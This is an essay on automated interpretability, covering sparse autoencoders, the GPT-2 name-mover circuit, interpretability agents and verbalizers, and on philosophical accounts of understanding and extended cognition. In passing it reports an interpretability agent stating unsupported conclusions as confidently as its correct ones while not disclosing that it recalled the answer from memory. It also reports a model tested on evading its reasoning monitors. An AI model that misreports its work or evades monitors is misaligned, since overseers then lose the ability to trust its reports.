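# AI-Assisted Interpretability and Human Understanding of AI Models

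## What it means for one AI system to explain another

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained model does by examining the computation inside it. Automated interpretability gives part of that work to other AI systems, which label the parts of a model, run experiments on them, or describe the model's internal states in English. The model being explained is the *subject model*, and the AI system that writes the explanation is the *explainer*. A person who reads the explainer's output may come to understand the subject model or only to rely on the explainer, and even that person often finds it hard to tell which has happened.

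### Activations, features and circuits

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. At each of its layers, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions are good, and those weights determine how the activations are computed, so no engineer decides what the numbers stand for.

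A *neuron* is a unit of the network that outputs a single number. Early interpretability research tried to explain models one neuron at a time, but most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond in several quite different contexts, so no short description fits them. Many researchers now think that combinations of neurons represent concepts. An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, called a *feature*.

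The usual tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a model while leaving the model itself unchanged. In the form that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = f(Eh + b)

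ĥ = g(Dz + c)

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and f and g are fixed functions. Training pulls ĥ towards h while keeping almost all the entries of z at zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examines autoencoders with as many as 131,000 entries, of which fewer than 60 were active at once. Because so few are active at a time, each entry is more likely than a neuron to stand for one recognisable thing.

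The procedure does not name that thing, so somebody still has to read the passages on which an entry is active and work out what they share. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, concedes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that "trained researchers need to carefully interpret" the output of such tools. There can be millions of features, and a person working full time would need about eight years to label one million of them at one minute each. The resulting dictionary would not show how the entries work together. To learn that, researchers look for a *circuit*, a set of model components that together carry out one task.

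### The indirect-object circuit

One of the best-known circuits is in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and they wanted to explain how. One simple way to do the task is to find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

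They traced the computation to *attention heads*. GPT-2 small has 144, twelve in each of its twelve layers. At a given token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far ("attends" to them) and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. Three groups of heads correspond to the steps of the procedure. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John" and record where the earlier "John" stood. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and reduce later heads' attention to "John". *Name mover heads* then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the end, where it becomes the model's prediction. The three name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head.

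The evidence for the name movers came from *interventions*, which change an internal state to test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, replaced one head's output with what the same head had produced on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 shrank it greatly. The researchers also tested whether these heads copy names in general. When they simulated one of these heads attending perfectly to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

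Even this account is incomplete. When the team disabled all three name movers at once, the lead of the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do not do this job took it over. The full circuit of 26 heads, with everything else in the attention layers held at average values, recovered 87% of the model's lead. But a deliberate search for missing parts found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. It took several people to produce this partial account of how a small model handles one type of sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the same type of sentence using sparse features, partly because the right answer is a single token and success is easy to score.

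Models have since grown much faster than hand analysis can follow, and GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. Another source of evidence, the reasoning that many models write before they answer, has also become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding rests largely on tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, but OpenAI took it as a reason to develop ways to audit models using more than their written reasoning.

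### A pipeline, an agent and a verbalizer

The simplest form of AI help is a fixed pipeline. People decide in advance what data to collect, and the explainer only reads it and writes a *label*, a short description of what a neuron, feature or component does. Most later work follows a 2023 OpenAI project, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text, took the 20 that most strongly activated a given neuron, and had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

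Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline of this sort for sparse autoencoders. It gives the explainer, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 40 snippets of text on which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked. One feature was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. The pipeline also scores each label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. The method's weak point is the choice of snippets. If they include only the strongest responses, the label tends to be specific but fails on weaker cases. If they are drawn evenly from the whole range, the label can become too broad to be useful. The explainer has no way to get other snippets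 that might show how broad the label should be.

An *interpretability agent* chooses its own experiments. An early one, MAIA, studied neurons in image models. Atkinson and Feucht describe how it could generate a picture, see how strongly a neuron responded, edit the picture and try again. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the attention heads of known circuits, including the one for the indirect-object task. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes down several hypotheses and specifies the next experiments, which ordinary software then runs. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

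In their record of one run, the agent studied name mover 9.9. In the initial data, the head attended at the final "to" to the person who wasn't the giver. When Gregory was the giver, for example, it attended to Joseph with weight 0.81. The agent listed five possible explanations, including that the head picks out recipients of gifts, that it picks out "the other person" whatever the verb, and that it merely favours names early in the sentence. It then proposed sentences with "talked to" and "listened to" in place of "gave", sentences with the names swapped, and sentences with three people. It finally described the head as a "human recipient identification" mechanism that works in social contexts and fails to activate for companies or celestial bodies.

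Experiments of this kind cost money. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), an agent like MAIA is impractical for a dictionary of thousands of features and becomes affordable only after another method has narrowed the list to a handful.

A *verbalizer* is a language model that takes in an activation and writes a description of it, without using snippets or experiments. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one together with a second model that turns the description back into an activation. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the activation at the end of that line, before the model wrote the second. The verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of a joke or rhyme, and Claude's second line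 did end in "rabbit".

A verbalizer's explanation is the easiest of the three to read, but reading it is not enough to check it. A person can look up the snippets behind a label, and an agent leaves a record of its experiments, but a verbalizer leaves only its text. The text about the rabbit also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket as if it were in the prompt, but it wasn't. A fluent but unfounded detail like this is called a *confabulation*. Anthropic points out that anyone can catch an invented quotation by looking at the prompt, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is harder to verify.

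### Truth, understanding and trust

Any explanation of this kind raises three questions: whether it is true of the subject model, whether the person who reads it understands the model, and what that person has to trust. These questions are easy to confuse because, in ordinary good teaching, a true explanation produces understanding and leaves the pupil less dependent on the teacher. The indirect-object task shows how an explanation can do well on one question and poorly on another.

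Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it correctly describes the subject model's processing, regardless of who reads it. The agent's account of head 9.9 is partly faithful, since the head attends to the recipient and raises the score of that name. But Haklay and colleagues also list the acronym task, in which the same GPT-2 small has to complete "The Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" with an "O". The published analysis of that task counts head 9.9 among the heads that copy the capital letter, so the head can hardly be specialized for human social life. However, the agent was asked to explain the head's role in one task, and its description may be good enough for that task.

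Another part of the account looks wrong even within the task. The agent concluded that the head passes on position and structure rather than the identity of a name. But its own measurements had shown the head's output pointing to the particular name with a probability near 1, and Wang and colleagues had found that the head copies names. The agent also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which no experiment in the run supports. It stated these claims as confidently as the parts it got right.

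A person can learn a true explanation without understanding why the model gets the answer right. For example, "Head 9.9 copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence" is a fair label, but it leaves out how the circuit identifies the recipient. In one test by Wang and colleagues, John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence adds that "Mary had a good day", and then John gives a bottle of milk to someone the model has to name. Someone who knows only the label has no reason to expect mistakes, since Mary is still the recipient. But anyone who understands that the circuit works by setting aside whichever name occurs twice will notice that both names now do, and will expect the model to make mistakes. It scored the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of such examples, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the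 added length did not cause the errors.

The researchers acknowledge that a person could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do with them. Still, the result is a prediction about new cases that follows from the reasons rather than the label.

A reader of the agent's final description has to trust that Claude Opus 4.1 chose sensible experiments and drew its conclusions from them, whereas a reader of the 2022 paper relies on its authors but can also download their code and repeat the interventions. Trust in Claude's experiments may be misplaced even when its description is correct, because Claude may be recalling the paper. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run anything, it listed the name movers from memory, including 9.9. It had never mentioned recognising the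 task during its analysis.

Understanding does not remove this dependence either. A student might learn the three steps from an AI tutor and correctly predict the trouble with "Mary had a good day". She would understand the reasons well enough to apply them to a new sentence, but every fact she reasoned from would have come from a system whose workings she cannot inspect. She could repeat one of the interventions herself on a model as small as GPT-2. For a much larger model, she would probably need another AI system to do it, and that system would also need to be checked. This difficulty may be called the *trust regress*.

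## Philosophical argument: what a person who understands can do

The student who foresees the trouble with "Mary had a good day" can do something that a person who read only the label cannot, even if both got all their facts from the same AI system. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have written a lot about this difference. Most of their examples are about house fires, climate change and gases, but their tests of whether someone understands those things can also be applied to people who read AI-written explanations.

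### Knowing why and understanding why

A person can know that GPT-2 small usually gets the indirect-object task right without knowing why. They can also know why only because someone told them. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a man who has often heard from serious news outlets that greenhouse gases are warming the earth, but has never thought about how. He knows why the earth is warming, but he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883. Páez concludes that the man does not understand why the earth is warming, because understanding includes being able to answer questions about what would happen in other circumstances.

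Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, drew up the best-known list of such abilities. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she considers a fact, p, and the reason for it, q. Say that p is that a house burned down and q is that its wiring was faulty. A person who understands why the house burned down can, in the right circumstances:

- follow somebody else's explanation of the fire;
- explain the fire in their own words;
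- conclude, from the information that the wiring was faulty, that a fire was likely;
- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, for instance about a barn with a damaged fuse box;
- give the wiring as the reason, on hearing that the house burned down;
- give the right reason for the fire in the barn, on hearing about that.

A good memory and some skill at paraphrase may help a person with the items about the house, but they won't help with the barn, which the original explanation never mentioned. Hills calls the whole set "cognitive control", and a person can have more or less of it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar standard from information theory, judging an explanation by how far it compresses observations and whether the understanding it communicates generalises.

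Not everyone accepts that knowing why and understanding why are different states. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett considers someone who knows that faulty wiring caused a house fire but has no idea how wiring could start one. Hills thinks most people would find it natural to say that this person knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why. Hazlett thinks the person could just as naturally say "I don't really know why the house burned down", and says it would be interesting to test what most people find natural. He may be right about how people use the words, but some people can still deal with the barn and others can't, and an engineer who has to anticipate a model's failures needs to be able to.

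### Learning from an explainer's word

Philosophers call it *testimony* when one person tells another something, and an explainer's label reaches its reader in much the same way. Testimony passes on knowledge easily. If a history teacher knows that Columbus reached America in 1492 and tells a pupil who has no reason to doubt her, the pupil now knows it too. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, contrasts this with learning to take a penalty kick. A player can understand and trust everything the coach says, but he still has to kick the ball himself to learn how.

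Hills and several other philosophers think that understanding is like the penalty kick. Hazlett calls them pessimists about testimony. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, describes the intuition behind their view as the idea that a person has to see the matter "for oneself". The pessimists' main argument is that understanding consists at least partly of abilities, and that nobody can give another person an ability by telling them something.

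Hazlett objects that such abilities result from understanding and are not part of it. A woman can predict the effects of a new policy because she understands why the climate is changing. He also doubts that abilities always take practice. Anyone who hears the chef Jacques Pépin's method for testing how well meat is cooked can do it the first time. When the thumb touches the index finger, the muscle below the thumb feels as firm as rare meat. Touching the middle finger as well makes it feel like medium-rare meat, and so on.

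The cooking example works because the listener already knows how to press a piece of meat and feel whether it is firm. Similarly, a reader needs to know what an attention head does to get much from an explanation of the indirect-object circuit. If Hazlett is right about the order, and the abilities only follow from understanding, then someone who fails on new cases probably doesn't understand, but someone who passes might have done so without understanding, for example by memorising a great many cases.

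Another pessimist argument is that understanding is an achievement, and that nobody achieves anything by being told. Hazlett replies with the example of a man who comes home to find his pillow in tatters and his dog chewing a scrap of it. The man understands at once why the pillow is ruined, without effort or a sudden feeling that everything fits together, so understanding requires neither. The feeling can also mislead people, an effect that later experiments have measured.

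Hazlett thinks that much of the dispute comes from an overly simple picture of testimony, in which a speaker states something and a hearer believes it. People who explain things also use comparisons, ask questions and answer objections. Walters (2025), in *Transmitting Understanding*, distinguishes three stages in the process and argues that, with this distinction in place, understanding can pass from one person to another. On either view, a bare statement is a poor way to produce understanding, and a good teacher can do better. A label is close to a bare statement. An explainer that answers follow-up questions is more like a teacher, but the reader still has to trust its answers.

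Malfatti argues that a speaker can help others understand something she doesn't understand herself. She imagines a science teacher, Lilith, who privately denies that people are warming the planet. Lilith reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, learns how their claims depend on one another, and teaches the theory faithfully without mentioning her doubts. She can also apply it. On a school trip, she could point to a retreating glacier and say how long it would last according to the theory. Malfatti concludes that Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself, because she rejects the best-supported account of it. Her pupils come to understand climate change because they believe what she teaches.

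If this is right, people could learn from an AI explainer without first settling whether it understands or believes anything. But Lilith understood the theory she was teaching, and what she taught came from climate scientists who understood the climate. An AI explainer may lack both advantages. Critics of a similar case, about a creationist who teaches evolution, have replied that the knowledge still has to exist somewhere in the chain that leads to the hearer. An explainer that describes the name movers is describing something Wang and colleagues have already studied. But if nobody has studied a feature, no person in the chain has that knowledge, and readers would do better to treat the explainer's label as a conjecture and look at the evidence.

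Malfatti's distinction between understanding a theory and understanding its subject also applies to people who read explanations. A reader could master the agent's account of head 9.9 as a mechanism for "human recipient identification", derive predictions from it and explain it to others. She would then understand the account, but whether she understood the head would depend on how the account relates to the facts.

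### Whether the explanation has to be true

Philosophers who hold that understanding must rest on truths are called *factivists*. Duncan Pritchard supports this view with another example of a house fire, which Páez quotes. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, but faulty wiring caused the fire. However coherent his explanation is, he doesn't understand why his house burned down.

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that science often gives understanding through statements known to be false. The ideal gas model describes molecules as spheres of no size that do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but people who use the model see how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. Elgin calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods" and says that a model is "true enough" when its inaccuracies do not matter for the purpose at hand. *Elgin on understanding*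 (Gordon, 2019) notes that she also requires a kind of know-how, so believing the model is not sufficient. Moderate factivists take a middle position, requiring the central claims to be true but not every detail.

Páez applies Elgin's idea to opaque AI models. He argues that an explanation in the traditional sense has to state the real causes of what it explains. People can inspect all the weights and the whole training set of a deep neural network and still be unable to trace a particular success or failure to a path through the network, so they cannot give a true causal explanation. But understanding does not require literal truth. An engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newton's physics, which is strictly false. Páez therefore recommends simpler stand-ins for the network, such as a decision tree that approximates its behaviour. He compares them to a subway map, which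 changes the distances between stations but has to get the lines and intersections right.

He accepts a stand-in on the conditions that it is as faithful as possible and that its users know where it breaks down. He also wants more than what psychologists call functional understanding, which for an opaque model means knowing what it is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs. Someone who settles for that, he writes, trusts the model "as one trusts a reliable oracle" and cannot tell whether the patterns it found in past data will hold in new data.

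Later work has most weakened this argument's claim that nobody can trace a network's decisions to particular paths inside it. Wang and colleagues did so for one kind of sentence and predicted a kind of mistake the model would make. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside models, as producing causal, falsifiable explanations. That is close to what Páez thought impossible. Where a true account is available, we can no longer justify preferring a useful false one on the grounds that true accounts are impossible. His argument still has some force, because even Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object circuit is incomplete and covers one narrow task. For most of what a large model does, people have only approximations or no explanation at all.

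Elgin's defence also covers less of what AI explainers write than it may seem to. A physicist who uses the ideal gas model knows that real molecules have a size and that this starts to matter at high pressure. A reader of the verbalizer's text about the rabbit had no such warning about the white jacket. Confabulations like this are falsehoods too, but nobody chose them to simplify something, and the reader does not know where they are. Páez similarly notes that explanations in ordinary language resemble everyday causal explanations more than any other kind does, but may still be rationalisations, however plausible they sound.

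The agent's account of head 9.9 falls somewhere between the ideal gas and the jacket. It is close enough to true for sentences about gifts. The account also includes a limit on where it applies, but the head also helps complete acronyms, which suggests that the real limit lies elsewhere. A reader who relied on the stated limit would misjudge when to stop using the account.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

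In a 2009 paper on computer simulations, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined opacity as a relation between a system and an agent. A system is opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if there is some epistemically relevant element of the system that X doesn't know at t. By this definition, a neural network is a black box to a particular agent at a particular time, though people often use the term as if it described the network alone. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that an element might be a step between input and output, and that it is epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another step or the final output.

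The definition refers to a particular agent, so an explainer that knew everything about a model would not, by that alone, make the model transparent to anyone else. It also refers to a time, so opacity can lessen. Humphreys describes a stronger form, *essential* opacity, in which the agent could never know all the relevant elements. Zednik points out that essential opacity depends on the agent's time, money and computing power, and that better techniques can therefore reduce it. Cheap automatic labelling is one such technique, although a person would still need about 1,400 hours to read a million labels at five seconds each.

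Zednik argues that different people need different explanations of a model, so no single way of making it transparent will work for everyone. In a system that estimates the risk of lending someone money, a bank teller who enters the data needs to know what the inputs mean and which output to pass on. An engineer who has to improve the system needs to know about its internal parameters or representations. Applicants and regulators have their own reasons for wanting an explanation. Knowing the parameters is not enough even for the developers, who can read every one of them but, Zednik observes, are often the first to ask for further explanation.

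This leaves room for a bad explanation that its audience likes. Páez warns that methods designed around what users prefer and expect tend to oversimplify. The two views are compatible if a person's job determines which question an explanation should answer, while the correctness of the answer depends on the system.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel divides transparency by what a person knows about the system. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with the data and machine used. A scientist may need it to tell a discovery from a hardware fault. Creel argues that a person can have one kind when the others are impossible, and should seek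 the kind that suits the task.

Her scheme needs some adjustment for trained networks, because their code is short and contains almost nothing of what they have learned. The three-step procedure for finding the indirect object corresponds to functional transparency, and the list of heads that carry out each step comes closest to structural transparency. A verbalizer's description of one activation, if true, gives a little run transparency, because it is about what the model was computing at one point in one text.

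Humphreys, Zednik, Creel and Páez are concerned with understanding the *system*, but scientists often want to use the system to understand the *world*. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the obstacle to this is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it models, and not the model's complexity by itself. She compares a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from pictures of their faces. The two are equally hard to interpret. But doctors already have good evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so the first network can add to their understanding of the disease. There is much less evidence connecting facial features to sexual orientation, so the second explains little, however accurate its guesses are.

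Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2024), reply that this holds only for a weak sense of understanding. They argue that people need to understand a network to *explain* something in the world with it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) defends the weak sense. On that view, a person who grasps how things in a domain are connected, even if only probabilistically, understands the domain to some degree, even without an explanation of it.

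Sullivan's argument offers no reassurance to someone who has to audit a model, because the auditor's subject is the model itself. If an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot is hiding something, evidence about the outside world can't replace evidence about the chatbot. Her reasoning does apply to explanations, however. An explanation is itself a kind of model of the network, and its readers also need evidence that connects it to the network. A simple, readable label that has not been tested by interventions has high link uncertainty in this extended sense.

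### Proofs that nobody can read through

In one case from mathematics, the result is hardly in doubt and only the understanding is missing. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needed five colours, and showed that the smallest such map had to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to check that the smallest such map could not contain any of these arrangements, so no map needs five colours.

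Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Mathematicians had been able to *survey* a proof, reading it through and seeing that each step followed, but nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a revered colleague, Simon, who announces results whose proofs are too long to write down. The others accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. He thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, but differs in that people have evidence that computers are reliable. That evidence comes from engineering and physics, so the theorem rests partly on experience.

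Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is only a way of checking that it is one, and that a new way of checking does not change what a proof is. Later developments have favoured checking. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that the program Coq could verify step by step. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) accompanied the release of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that the program Lean can check.

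Neither Teller's reply nor Gonthier's program gives anyone more understanding of the theorem. People can verify a result without understanding it. Mathematicians understand part of the proof, since they can explain its overall strategy and try it on other problems. But if someone asks why a particular arrangement cannot occur, they may only be able to answer that the computer checked it.

A person who reads an explanation of an AI model is usually worse off than these mathematicians. A proof checker applies fixed rules to every step, and people can examine the small program that does this. There are no such rules for checking an English sentence about what a model is "planning", so its readers may lack verification as well as understanding.

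### Three readers of one label

Suppose an explainer tells Anna, Ben and Clara that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is a name mover, which attends to the name that has occurred only once and copies it to the end of the sentence. Anna can repeat this. Ben can also apply it. Given "When Tom and Lucy left the museum, Lucy handed a ticket to", he predicts that the head will attend to "Tom" and make "Tom" more likely. Clara can do this too, and she can also predict what will happen if someone disables the head. She says the model will probably still output "Tom", because she knows that other heads take over, as Wang and colleagues found. Someone who knew only the label would expect the model to lose the name.

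On Hills's account, Anna knows what the head does but has little or no understanding of why the model says "Tom". Ben has some, since he can draw the right conclusion about a sentence he has never seen. He would have more if he could also work out why the model sometimes fails, which would require knowing about the heads that set aside the repeated name. Hills's list has no separate item for removing a part. Páez, who stresses questions about what would have happened if things had been different, has a clearer reason to rank Clara above Ben. If Ben has merely noticed which names go with which sentences, Páez would call his understanding functional. Clara's answer depends on how the head fits in with the other parts, which is what Páez requires for understanding a decision.

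Pessimists about testimony would say that the explainer gave all three the same knowledge, and that Ben and Clara did the rest themselves. Hazlett could reply that a fuller explanation might have given Anna the understanding that gives Ben his ability. Clara, at least, must have learned from another source that other heads can take over, because the label contains nothing about it.

Suppose the explainer had told them, as the agent did, that the head identifies human recipients. Ben would still do well on sentences about gifts. A factivist would say that he doesn't understand why the head behaves as it does, because the reason he gives is false, or at least false about something central. Elgin could say that the account is true enough for these sentences but not for acronyms. Anna could still repeat what she had heard, and neither side would count that as understanding. Clara's correct answer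 about removal would show that she knows something about the circuit, but not that the description of the head was right.

The model remains opaque to all three by Humphreys's strict definition, and to the researchers who found the circuit, because nobody knows all the relevant elements. Zednik would ask what each reader needs to do. Ben may know enough to choose test sentences, but an engineer who plans to change the model's behaviour by removing the head needs what Clara knows. In Creel's terms, Ben has some functional transparency and Clara has some structural transparency as well, while Anna has only a sentence about the algorithm that she can't use. None of them knows what happened in a particular run until they look at its activations. Sullivan's question arises only if one of them wants to learn about something outside the model. For example, Clara would need evidence about people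 to conclude that they also find the recipient by setting aside the repeated name.

Even if someone reran the interventions and confirmed every word of the correct label, Anna still could not apply it to the sentence about Tom and Lucy. She could ask the explainer about that sentence and pass on its answer. Whether this would count as her own understanding depends partly on whether extended cognition, the view that tools outside the body can be part of a person's thinking, is correct.

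## Philosophical argument: whether understanding can belong to a person together with a tool

If Anna passes on the explainer's answer about Tom and Lucy, most people would say that the explainer worked it out and she only repeated it. Defenders of extended cognition think that such judgements sometimes wrongly treat a tool as separate from the person's thinking. Their best-known examples are about memory and calculation, so they need further argument to extend the claim to understanding.

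### Otto's notebook

Players of the video game Tetris have to judge whether a falling shape will fit into a gap. Mentally rotating the shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, take these figures from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's rotation of the shape seems to be part of her thinking, and they see no good reason to treat rotation on the screen differently just because it happens outside her skull.

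Under what philosophers call the *parity principle*, if something outside a person's head does a job that everyone would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of that person's thinking.

The paper then applies the idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They also describe a Twin Otto, who is the same as Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, so he and Otto have different beliefs even though their brains are alike.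 Clark and Chalmers say in a note that their names are listed in order of how strongly each believes the central thesis.

They don't think that everything a person can look up is part of her mind. Otto's case has four features that make it a clear one:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
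- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were less certain about the last feature, because people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. They expected the internet to lack several of these features for most users. But they saw no reason in principle why another person could not serve the same function as the notebook, as when one member of a very interdependent couple remembers things for the other.

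### An agent and a verbalizer in place of the notebook

Suppose Anna now audits language models for a living. She has an interpretability agent like the one that studied head 9.9, and a verbalizer like the one that described the rabbit.

The verbalizer could easily become a constant in her working life if she reads its descriptions all day and rarely judges a model without them. The agent probably could not, because it is too expensive to use on everything and Anna would turn to it only occasionally. Clark and Chalmers say that a single look at a guidebook would be much less likely to give Otto a standing belief. Both tools may also run on a company's servers. New Scientist reports that Clark worries about the vulnerability of people who extend their minds into online services that could become unavailable. On the original account, short interruptions do no harm, since Otto showers without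 his notebook and Inga sometimes sleeps, but a company would do more damage by withdrawing the verbalizer permanently.

The verbalizer is also easy to access, because it turns an activation into ordinary English in one step. The agent's finished reports are just as easy to read, but any question they don't answer requires new experiments. Slowness alone would not rule out the agent as part of a person's understanding. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga's friend believes the museum is on 53rd Street, even though her memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They would hesitate to say so if she struggled to retrieve the address and got mixed results. Running a series of experiments is closer to that struggle, or to finding something out for the first time.

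Anna meets the condition of automatic endorsement if she accepts whatever either tool writes, but then she also accepts invented details like the white jacket. If she checks quotations against the prompt and reads through the agent's experiments before believing its conclusions, she doesn't meet the condition.

New output from either tool does not meet the condition of earlier endorsement. Otto accepted the address before he wrote it down, but Anna has never considered the verbalizer's next sentence. Clark and Chalmers could drop this condition, but they would then need another way to avoid saying that Anna already believes everything the explainer would tell her if she asked. Critics call this problem *cognitive bloat*.

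The closest match to Otto's notebook is a file of explanations that Anna has read, accepted and saved. She consults it every day, finds the entries at once and doesn't question them. On this account, she may believe that head 9.9 is a name mover even when she can't recall it unaided. The file extends her memory for labels, but a wrong entry would give her a false belief, as the wrong entry in Twin Otto's notebook does for him.

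*Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) offers a reason why AI systems fit the conditions awkwardly. Early work on extended cognition was mostly about memory, where a good tool keeps things as the user left them, whereas generative AI produces material of its own. The paper compares older tools to a potter's clay, which responds to the hands, and generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements. A tool usually goes unnoticed because it does just what its user wants. But a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements can also feel like part of her arm, and she may not be fully aware of how much it is steering her.

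### Being connected to a process and being part of it

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that a connection between Otto's thinking and his notebook doesn't show that some of his thinking happens in the notebook. The kidneys can't filter blood unless the heart pumps it to them, but no filtering happens in the heart. Adams and Aizawa call the mistake the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. They add that thinking involves representations with a meaning of their own, while ink marks have a meaning only because people have agreed on how to read them.

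Clark replies that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because of the role it plays in guiding what he does, not just because it is connected to him. The notebook doesn't think on its own, but neither does a single neuron, which can still be part of a system that thinks. The notebook's symbols get their meaning from convention, but people can also think with conventional symbols in their heads, for instance by picturing the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram.

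An AI explainer is harder to dismiss in this way than a notebook, because it lists hypotheses and designs experiments to tell them apart, which looks much more like thinking. But even if this is thinking, it may not be Anna's thinking. The more the agent resembles a thinker, the more natural it is to say that someone else reached the conclusion and told her.

Robert Rupert accepts that people's thinking depends heavily on tools but holds that it still takes place within the person. He argues that this view, known as *embedded* cognition, explains the same behaviour without counting tools as part of the mind. He also points out that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. People who have learned to pair one word with another find it harder to learn a new partner for the first word, whereas Otto can cross out an entry in his notebook and write a new one without that difficulty. A psychologist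 who treated both as memory would find fewer laws that apply to all memory.

Clark and Chalmers regard differences like these as shallow. They argue that Otto walked to the museum for the same simple reason Inga did: he wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street. They think mentioning the notebook in every explanation of Otto's actions would be as pointless as mentioning Inga's memory in every explanation of hers.

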